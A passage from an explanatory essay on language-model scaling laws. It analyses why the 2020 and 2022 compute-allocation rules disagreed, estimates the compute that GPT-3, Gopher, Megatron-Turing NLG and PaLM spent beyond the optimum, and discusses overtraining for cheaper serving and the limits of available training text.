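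To measure the combined effect, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula, in which the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, to generate artificial training curves for 20 models. The models had between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table. When Pearce and Song analyzed the curves without counting the embedding table, the exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with a corrected set, both close to the 0.73 reported in 2020.

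They also derived the slope at each model size, which shows that the relation is not a power law at all when the count leaves out the table. With the corrected constants, their equation gives these values:

| Parameters outside the table | Table's share of all parameters | Local exponent for the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
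| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

A straight line fitted to the small models averages the slopes across that range. Anyone who extends it to GPT-3's size applies a slope of 0.7 or 0.8 where the true slope is close to 0.5.

Pearce and Song then trained five real models on a collection of books. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The models were tiny and processed passages of only 16 tokens, but the comparison isolates the effect of the counting method because nothing else changed.

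### Closing the gap step by step

Porian and colleagues instead began by reproducing the 2020 result, then corrected its method one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. With the 2020 study's batch size, learning-rate schedule and method of counting parameters, they got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86, close to the uncorrected 0.88. The table shows the results of the later steps for one of the collections, RefinedWeb. R² measures how closely the points fit a straight line on log-log axes, with 1 a perfect fit.

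| Method | Exponent for the best size | R² | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer included | 0.71 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer, the last step of the network, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, perhaps because their models used the same table of numbers for input and output. Looking up an input token in that table takes almost no computation, but using the table to score the whole vocabulary takes a lot. The omission made the count about 10% too low for the larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest.

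Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than 79 million parameters would finish training before warmup ended. To train properly, small models had to run for longer than would otherwise have been best. This made their best token counts too high, so data seemed to need little further growth as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

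The batch size hurt small models in a similar way. At 524,288 tokens per update, a model with 10 million parameters gets through 200 million tokens in 381 updates, which is probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and their correction from 0.88 to 0.73 was meant to address it. Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings on small models, including the learning rate and how much the optimizer smooths its recent measurements. They then fitted power laws to the results to choose the settings for larger models.

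One possible weakness is that they tuned these settings for runs at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio they then found to be best. They acknowledge this and report that further checks suggest it made little difference. They did no tuning on the second text collection and still got 0.52 there.

Each of these runs took very little compute. The largest used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would cost about $50 at the rental price that puts GPT-3's computation at $600,000. OpenAI could have found a better split between model size and training data without larger experiments, but it would have needed to know which settings to correct.

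### Where the explanations conflict

The two 2024 studies agree that the 2022 exponent is about right, that the learning-rate schedule explains little of the disagreement, and that the 2020 parameter count was wrong for small models. They also add almost the same number of parameters that the 2020 count left out. Pearce and Song add the input table, and Porian and colleagues add the output layer, which is the same size.

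Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the counting error explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the error alone raises the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Porian and colleagues found that correcting it lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.71, a little over a third of the gap to 0.5. They attribute the rest about equally to warmup and optimizer settings.

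Part of the difference probably comes from the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated models with as few as 790 parameters outside the embedding table, which is nearly the whole model at that size, while Porian and colleagues started at 5 million. The order of the corrections also matters because the errors overlap. Someone who fixed the warmup first might attribute a larger share of the total error to it.

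Pearce and Song's simulation also assumes that models of every size train equally well, but in 2020 the small models trained worse than the large ones. The simulation therefore measures the effect of the counting error alone. The counting error may have raised the exponent to about 0.75, poor settings for small models may have raised it further to 0.88, and the batch-size correction may then have removed roughly that second increase. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain why the published 0.73 is so close to the simulated figures.

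Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice president who co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reviewed this dispute and the wider evidence on scaling laws in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). According to a Chinese summary of the review, DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), Weng sees the 2020 result as a local approximation for small models rather than an outright mistake. This is fair to the 2020 measurements but too lenient on OpenAI's advice, which was for models far larger than any it had measured. Small models mattered because the 2020 errors were largest there, not because of their size alone. Pearce and Song got an exponent of 0.49 from models with under 5 million parameters once they counted everything.

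### A bug, as one researcher remembers it

Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI at the time of the 2020 law, argued in a July 2026 blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, that a bug caused the result. According to a sensational Chinese article about his case, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, OpenAI trained all its models on about 130 billion tokens. The learning rate shrank to zero by the end, so the loss leveled off there and more data seemed unlikely to help. By this account, Kaplan and colleagues' report that their results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule" was true for runs with that limit on tokens but not for unlimited data.

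Almeida and DeepMind both blame the learning-rate schedule, but for different reasons. DeepMind argued that the loss partway through a run is too high because the learning rate has not yet shrunk, while Almeida argues that the loss at the end looks too flat because the learning rate has shrunk. Experiments make his explanation of the disagreement unlikely. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 law, the best run for each budget used less than 10 billion tokens, and by then the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. The 2020 recipe for a budget of 1 petaflop-day uses about 20 billion tokens, at which point the same schedule would have lowered the learning rate by only 6%. The flattening came much later, so it may have encouraged people to think that more data was useless, but it can hardly have changed the slope of a line fitted to such early points.

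"Bug" is also a loose word for choices that Kaplan and colleagues described openly. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary, argues that any team running the study under the conditions of 2020 would have got the same biased curve. That is too lenient on OpenAI, at least on warmup. Porian and colleagues note that a chart in the 2020 paper already showed best run lengths close to or below the 3,000 warmup updates for many budgets. An attentive reader could have seen from it that the small models were stopping before their training had properly begun.

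According to 新智元, quite a few people, including Almeida, vaguely sensed at the time that something was wrong. The article names nobody else and cites no record from 2020. Almeida admits that he missed the bug himself because the schedule looked so carefully chosen. His memory of unease, six years later, is not evidence that OpenAI knew its advice was wrong when it trained GPT-3. The article is also unreliable on other points. For example, it presents the claim that models learn French grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English as research, but *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traces it to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

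Almeida asks for a corrective note on the 2020 paper. The 2024 experiments would justify one, even if they point to different causes.

### The error in the 2022 paper

The 2022 paper that corrected OpenAI's scaling laws also contained a mistake in its third estimate, which used a single formula for the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted that formula.

They found that the original fit had stopped too early. A fitting program adjusts the constants until further changes barely reduce the total error. DeepMind's program used the average error over all the runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so it stopped while the constants could still be improved. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that DeepMind's researchers publicly acknowledged the mistake.

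Rounding made the problem worse. At the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the formula's penalty for limited data by 15%.

Pearce and Song list both sets of constants. The last three rows of this table follow from putting them into the formula, which is why the 109 trillion tokens in the last row differ somewhat from the 94 trillion that the 2022 paper printed:

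| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α (model size) | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β (data) | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| Best data for Gopher's budget | 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
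| Best data for a model with a trillion parameters | 109 trillion tokens | 16 trillion tokens |

The corrected formula gives a model size and amount of training data very close to those DeepMind used, which were 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The audit strengthened the case for growing model size and training data in equal proportion, because all three methods now agree.

The correction also changed the forecast of the loss, which matters more to an investor. The corrected floor is higher, so less loss is left to remove. Raising compute tenfold from Gopher's budget lowers the predicted loss by 0.05 nats instead of 0.07.

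A developer with only small runs would find it hard to choose between the two sets of constants. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, both predict a loss of 2.63 nats. For Chinchilla, the original constants predict 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97. But for a model with a trillion parameters, the recommended amounts of training text differ almost sevenfold.

### How far small errors travel

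If the exponent for model size is off by 0.05, as in DeepMind's third fit, the recommended size is off by 26% after a hundredfold increase in compute and by a factor of two after a millionfold increase. If it is off by 0.23, the difference between the two studies, the size is off by factors of 2.9 and 24. The error factor for the ratio of tokens to parameters is the square of the one for size, because a larger model can be trained on proportionally fewer tokens with the same compute.

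Weng added a simulation to her review that lets readers change the precision of the measured losses, the amount of noise and the range of the fit. DeepTech深科技 describes how slight changes to these settings lead to very different recommendations for a large model. The problem is hard to check in published work. The survey by Li and colleagues covered 51 papers on scaling laws, most of which left out details that others would need to reproduce the fit, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*

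Changing the question a scaling law answers can change its recommendation much more than an error in the fit can. DeepMind's formula treats every token as new. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the text at 5 trillion tokens and lets the developer train on it repeatedly and combine several models into one system. Its formula adds a term for overfitting and another for the benefit of combining models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ FLOPs, the new formula recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters, counted across all the models in the system.

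That budget is more than 300,000 times GPT-3's. Vegesna and colleagues report that their rule for choosing training settings stays close to the best at 16 times the compute they used to fit it, which is a good result but only a small part of the extrapolation to that budget. Their figure is more useful as evidence that the best model size depends on what the developer may vary than as a plan for a model to build.

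### Why a straight line gave no warning

The close fit to a straight line that gave investors confidence in the 2020 law is weak evidence that the law divides compute correctly between model size and data. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method, they got an exponent of 0.84 with an R² of 0.999. Their corrected method gave 0.50 with an R² of 0.997, so the wrong exponent had the slightly better fit. Its 95% confidence interval was also narrow, from 0.82 to 0.85, because such an interval covers random variation between runs but not systematic error. The warmup and the omission of the output layer from the compute count penalized or favored small models by an amount that changed smoothly with size, which changed the slope of the line without bending it.

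The loss gave no warning either. Suppose that DeepMind's corrected formula is exactly true, and that two developers start with the same well-chosen model at 10²⁰ FLOPs. One then follows the best split, and the other lets model size grow as C^0.73. The formula predicts these losses:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with the best split | Loss with the 2020 exponent | Size of the second model relative to the best |
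|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.6 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.7 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 2.06 | 4.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 2.00 | 7.4 |

Both columns of losses fall smoothly, and the second developer could predict the later runs well from a curve fitted to the early ones. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, that developer's model has 710 billion parameters when 96 billion would have been best, yet its loss is only 0.04 nats higher than with the best split. The best split would have reached that same higher loss with about a quarter of the compute.

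A funder in 2020 had good grounds for the first premise, that a developer can forecast the loss of a larger run, and GPT-3's loss then matched the forecast. The same evidence did not support the second premise, that the developer knows how to divide the budget, because a successful forecast only confirms what loss to expect if the developer keeps dividing budgets the same way.

The forecast was reliable only over a limited range. Pearce and Song attribute the 2020 exponent for loss against compute to the same small models and uncounted embeddings, and also to the formula's lack of a floor for loss. They recommend that researchers count all parameters and compute, and include a floor.

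Comparing two models trained on the same budget, one larger and one trained on more data, could have exposed the problem with the split, as long as each used settings suited to its size. DeepMind ran such a comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs, and the smaller model did better. At the rental price used above for GPT-3, each run would cost about $1,900.

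## What the misallocated budgets cost

Developers who followed the 2020 advice used more compute than they needed for the loss they reached. The compute multiplier measures this excess as the ratio of the training compute that two methods need to reach the same loss. Nobody has retrained GPT-3 with a better split of compute between model size and training data, but DeepMind's loss formula can be used to estimate the result. The calculations below use the corrected constants that Pearce and Song list.

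### GPT-3, step by step

With those constants, the formula is

L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658

OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The penalty for limited size is

482.0 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 = 482.0 / 8,134 = 0.059

and the penalty for limited data is

2,085.43 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 2,085.43 / 15,788 = 0.132

The reducible loss is their sum, 0.191 nats, and more than two thirds of it comes from the shortage of data.

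GPT-3's training used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. The best split of that compute is 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, which gives a reducible loss of 0.175 nats, with 0.090 from limited model size and 0.085 from limited data. This is 0.016 nats below GPT-3's reducible loss, a difference of less than 1% of its total loss of about 2.01.

To turn the difference into compute, note that the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178 when a developer always uses the best split. The compute multiplier is therefore

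(0.1913 / 0.1751)^(1 / 0.1783) = 1.0927^5.61 = 1.64

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 1.6 times as much compute as it needed. A model with 41 billion parameters, trained on 777 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss. At $2.74 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, training GPT-3 would cost about $600,000, of which about $235,000, or 39%, is excess. OpenAI paid several million dollars at the prices of the time, and the same share of that would be excess.

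### Four oversized models

The same steps for three later models give the following estimates. The last column uses the same 2026 rental price.

| Model | Parameters and tokens | Reducible loss | Best split of the same compute | Reducible loss with the best split | Compute multiplier | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 0.191 | 53 billion, 990 billion | 0.175 | 1.6 | $0.24 million |
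| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 0.182 | 67 billion, 1.2 trillion | 0.161 | 2.0 | $0.48 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 0.178 | 89 billion, 1.6 trillion | 0.146 | 2.9 | $1.1 million |
| PaLM | 540 billion, 780 billion | 0.133 | 154 billion, 2.7 trillion | 0.121 | 1.7 | $2.0 million |

The multiplier depends almost entirely on tokens per parameter, because the exponents for size and data are close. Megatron-Turing NLG had half a token per parameter and the worst multiplier, and GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens and the best. PaLM's multiplier is close to GPT-3's, but Google used eight times as much compute, so it spent more than eight times as much on the excess.

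Microsoft and Nvidia fared worst. They used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which by this estimate reached a reducible loss of 0.178. GPT-3's compute could have reached a slightly lower loss, 0.175, if it had been split optimally between model size and training data.

All these figures are rough. DeepMind fitted its formula to models with no more than about 16 billion parameters, using its own text and tokenizer. The four models in the table had different data, tokenizers and architectures, and far fewer tokens per parameter than most of the runs behind the fit. The multipliers also depend on the formula's constants, and DeepMind's original ones give 2.4, 3.1, 4.9 and 2.9, in the order of the table.

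Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla partly checks the corrected figures. The corrected formula predicts that their losses differ by 0.026 nats, but their perplexities on the standard set of Wikipedia articles differ by 0.08 nats. This suggests that the corrected figures are not exaggerated, but we can't use it to determine the size of the multiplier, because some of that gap comes from Chinchilla's better optimizer and the formula describes a different body of text. The order of the four models is the most reliable part of the table, since both sets of constants put GPT-3 first and Megatron-Turing NLG last.

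### Why the penalty was small and why it grows

The valley in an IsoFLOP curve has a nearly flat bottom. A developer who makes the model somewhat too large lowers the size penalty almost as much as the shortage of data raises the other one. Further out, the size penalty has little left to give, while the data penalty keeps rising by 29% with each doubling of the model. The corrected formula gives these costs at any budget:

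| Model size relative to the best | Increase in reducible loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3% | 1.2 |
| Double | 3% | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 13% | 1.9 |
| 8 times | 29% | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 54% | 11 |

A small difference in loss also corresponds to a large difference in compute, because lowering the reducible loss by 1% takes almost 6% more compute. This is why GPT-3 could be within 1% of the best total loss for its budget and still have used 1.6 times the compute needed to reach its loss.

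The 2020 exponent makes the oversizing worse as budgets grow. Model size grows as C^0.73 under the 2020 law and as C^0.51 under the corrected formula, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the recommended model another 1.65 times too large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, work out the consequence in an appendix. They treat DeepMind's formula as exactly true, divide each budget by the 2020 rule, and calculate how much compute the best split would have needed to reach the same loss. Their version of the 2020 rule is

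N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They used DeepMind's original constants. The last column repeats the calculation with the corrected ones.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Multiplier, original constants | Multiplier, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |
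| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the 2020 and 2022 rules give almost the same model size. Kaplan and colleagues studied budgets in this range, so following their rule there wasted almost no compute and revealed no problem. The waste became noticeable only in larger runs, which were too expensive to repeat.

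The model sizes in this table are somewhat high because Gundlach and colleagues leave out the 2020 batch-size correction. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the table lists 7.7 billion parameters, while DeepMind read the 2020 law as recommending 4.7 billion. The appendix also gives a simpler power law for large budgets, but at 10²³ FLOPs it yields a multiplier of 3.0, compared with 7.3 from the exact equation.

The row for GPT-3 shows that OpenAI saved compute by not following its own rule closely. Under the rule, it would have trained 513 billion parameters on 102 billion tokens, which by the corrected constants takes 5.4 times the compute of the best split. It actually used 1.6 times. Other developers also trained on about 300 billion tokens instead of the smaller amounts that the rule implied. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as a typical budget for 2023 and quote the multiplier of 3.7 as the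 gain from changing rules, but they acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. Their figure assumes that developers followed the old rule exactly, and the actual models wasted less compute than that.

### The cost of serving an oversized model

A developer trains a model once but may use it for years. For each token, a forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, therefore needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. The model with 41 billion parameters that would have reached the same loss needs 8.2 × 10¹⁰, less than a quarter as much. At two bytes per parameter, it also takes up 82 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 for GPT-3.

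Training takes 6ND operations and serving T tokens takes 2NT, so the two are equal when T is 3D. GPT-3 reaches that point after 900 billion served tokens. The excess from serving catches up with the excess from training sooner:

1.2 × 10²³ / (2 × 134 × 10⁹) ≈ 460 billion tokens

The top line is the training compute that a better split would have saved, and 134 billion is the number of surplus parameters. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that demand for a popular model can exceed billions of tokens a day. Within eight months at two billion tokens a day, OpenAI would have wasted more compute on serving GPT-3 than it had wasted on training it. For a heavily used model, the multipliers in the first table therefore leave out most of the compute that a bad split wastes.

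Hoffmann and colleagues did not factor in the lower cost of running a smaller model and adapting it to new tasks when they chose Chinchilla's size. They treated those savings as a bonus.

### Paying more for training to save on use

If serving costs matter, the best model is smaller than the compute-optimal one. A developer can overtrain it, which means giving it more tokens than the 2022 rule recommends so that it reaches the same loss as a larger model. Sardana and colleagues restate the problem as finding the N and D that minimize

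6ND + 2NT

for a chosen loss, where T is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. They solve it numerically. The condition for the best choice is still simple:

α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β) × (1 + T / 3D)

If the developer expects to serve no tokens, T is zero and this is the 2022 condition. If the developer expects to serve three tokens for every training token, the last factor is 2, so the best model is small enough that its weighted size penalty is twice its weighted data penalty.

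Suppose a developer wants the loss of a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters, which by the corrected formula takes 1.3 trillion tokens and 5.42 × 10²³ FLOPs. A model half that size needs 3.2 trillion tokens and 6.82 × 10²³ FLOPs to reach the same loss. The extra training takes 1.40 × 10²³ FLOPs, and each served token saves 2 × 35 × 10⁹ = 7 × 10¹⁰. The developer breaks even after

1.40 × 10²³ / (7 × 10¹⁰) = 2.0 × 10¹² tokens

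At the rental price used above, and if chips were equally busy in training and serving, the developer would pay about $270,000 more to train the smaller model and save 13 cents on every million tokens served. The savings would cover the extra training cost after about two trillion tokens, or 200 days at ten billion a day. At 7.6 trillion served tokens, the smaller model is the best possible choice and lowers total compute by 24%.

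| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Served tokens to break even with the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 5.4 × 10²³ | – |
| 35 billion | 3.2 trillion | 93 | 6.8 × 10²³ | 2.0 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 23 trillion | 1,300 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 18 trillion |

A second halving, from 35 billion to 17.5 billion parameters, saves compute overall only after about 50 trillion served tokens, much later than the first. Under the formula, no amount of text is enough for a model below about 10 billion parameters to reach the target, because the size penalty alone exceeds it.

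"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" reports similar cases, calculated with DeepMind's original constants. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve two trillion tokens can save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead. For 30-billion-parameter quality and ten trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. The gain nearly vanishes at low demand, where the best model for 7-billion-parameter quality and 100 billion served tokens has 6 billion parameters.

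These savings depend on the formula holding at ratios DeepMind never tried. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout that range, although only the smallest models went past 1,000. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more text would help at extreme ratios. The 23 trillion tokens in the last row of the table above are therefore probably too few. They also found no evidence of a minimum size below which a small model can't catch up, but this doesn't rule one out, since the formula itself has a minimum and still predicts that the loss keeps falling forever as text is added.

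The developer also has to forecast demand before training. A company that expects ten trillion tokens of use and gets one trillion would have done better with the 2022 split.

### How developers left the 2022 optimum

Large models with few tokens per parameter kept appearing for a few months after Chinchilla, as runs already planned came to an end. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists BLOOM-176B in July 2022 with 2.2 and GLM-130B in August with 3.1. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, had 22, close to the 2022 rule. But according to Sardana and colleagues, Meta's researchers gave the lower cost of running small models as a motive for the LLaMA series, and its successors moved far from the rule:

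| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 248 |
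| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |

The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the 2022 ratio.

By the corrected formula, Meta used 1.7 times as much compute to train Llama 3-70B as the best split would have needed for the same loss, and Google used 1.7 times as much for PaLM. But Llama 3-70B takes only three eighths as much compute per served token as a compute-optimal model with the same loss, while PaLM takes 4.6 times as much. Because Meta publishes its models for others to run, much of the saving in compute goes to its users.

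Overtraining has since become normal. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked 257 models whose developers report both parameter and training token counts. Among those that use all their parameters on every token, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models with downloadable weights has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

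Many of the newest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters, or 400 for each of the 37 billion it uses on any one token. For Kimi K2, the ratios are 15.5 and 484. The active parameters determine the serving cost, so these developers have also made models that are cheap to run. But the 2022 experiments used models that apply all their parameters to every token, so they don't show which ratio to compare with the 2022 figure of 20.

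The medians also fell for a simpler reason than careful forecasting of demand. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters fell from 1,900 to 39 as the models got larger. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" had criticized developers for training every model on about 300 billion tokens. Meta also used roughly the same amount of text for every model, but it used fifty times as much, so even its largest model had almost twice the ratio the paper recommended.

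The newer practice of having a model attempt a question many times and keeping the best answer strengthens the case for small models, because it multiplies the tokens generated. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining is worthwhile when a budget has to cover both training and this repeated sampling.

### Text as the scarce input

The 2022 revision greatly increased the recommended amount of training text. A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which costs about $69 million at the rental price used above, should use only 370 billion tokens under the 2020 rule but 10 trillion under the corrected formula. Under the 2020 rule, only a budget 200,000 times larger would require 10 trillion tokens.

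The amount of usable text depends mainly on how strictly one defines "usable". In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the pages contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of this without much loss of quality, and that repetition could multiply the usable amount by up to five, giving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

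The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would be as large as the effective stock of text in about 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. A compute-optimal run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, or 160,000 times GPT-3's compute.

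The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much smaller figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says training sets are already approaching it. The training sets for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had exceeded that figure by 2024, so it can't be a hard limit on how much text developers will use. It may still be roughly the point at which they have to accept lower-quality text, generate their own or repeat what they have. Huang and colleagues write that high-quality text, rather than compute, now limits pretraining.

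Repeating text works well at first. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to about four passes, or epochs, did almost no harm compared with fresh text, that useful gains continued to about 16, and that they ended by 40. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, their formula replaces the number of tokens with a smaller, effective number, in which each further repeat adds less:

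effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) / R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Huang and colleagues fitted an R* of 14.6 for models with 100 unique tokens per parameter. At that value, four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text, 16 epochs to 10.4 times as much, and 40 epochs to 14.6 times as much. The equivalent never exceeds 15.6 times, however many epochs are run.

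The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, because the lowest value it can give a repeated token is zero. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

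For a fixed collection of text, Chai and Xiong predict a point beyond which extra compute makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between model size and passes over the text (epochs). With half a billion tokens, that point comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Larger models also tolerate less repetition of the same text. In a separate set of runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. These are very small models trained with one recipe, and work by Vegesna and colleagues on combining models suggests that other recipes can go further. But the result undermines the idea that a developer with a fixed stock of text can always lower the loss by adding compute.

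Developers can also change their training data or method. The safety report describes models that generate solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check, keeping the correct ones for training. The report also identifies images and video as much larger sources of data. Huang and colleagues changed the method by feeding the output of a model's last layer for each token into its input for the next. At a fixed model size, this reached the same loss with up to 47% less unique text, although their largest model had only 778 million parameters.

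### Whether "misallocated" is fair

Pearce and Song write that the difference between the two scaling laws led developers to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently. This is right as a share of the budgets, since the four models in the first table needed only a little over half of their combined compute. But the excess, not counting the cost of serving the models, comes to about $3.8 million at 2026 prices and several times that at the prices of the time, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic now spends on research compute in half a year.

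Calling a budget misallocated can also imply that the developer should have known better, which is mostly unfair to OpenAI in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had produced the most thorough study of the question, and GPT-3 used more data than their rule called for. The comparison that DeepMind later ran at 10²¹ FLOPs would have taken only 0.6% of GPT-3's compute, but by the corrected formula its two models differ by just 0.009 nats. A careful team can detect such a difference, as Huang and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.0014 nats between repeated runs of one of their small models. But with the settings of 2020, which held back small models, the comparison might well have favored the wrong model.

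The misallocation is harder to excuse as the budgets grow. By the time Microsoft and Nvidia planned a model with 530 billion parameters, a small experiment on the split between model size and data would have cost little compared with the run it might have improved, and earlier work gave them a reason to try one. Baidu's 2017 results had suggested that data should grow faster than model size, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a way to calculate the cheapest combination in 2019. DeepMind had less reason than most to limit the text it used to train Gopher, because it had assembled eight times as much as it used. DeepMind then paid for the 400 runs that exposed the mistake.

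Calling the budgets misallocated also assumes that everyone had the same goal. A company that wants to show what a very large model can do may reasonably accept a loss 0.016 nats higher than it could have had. A company that serves trillions of tokens would also reject Chinchilla's split, because 70 billion parameters is too many for that purpose. But the developers of 2020 to 2022 can't claim that they chose large models to save on something else, because their models cost more to train and to run than they had to for the loss they reached.

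## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

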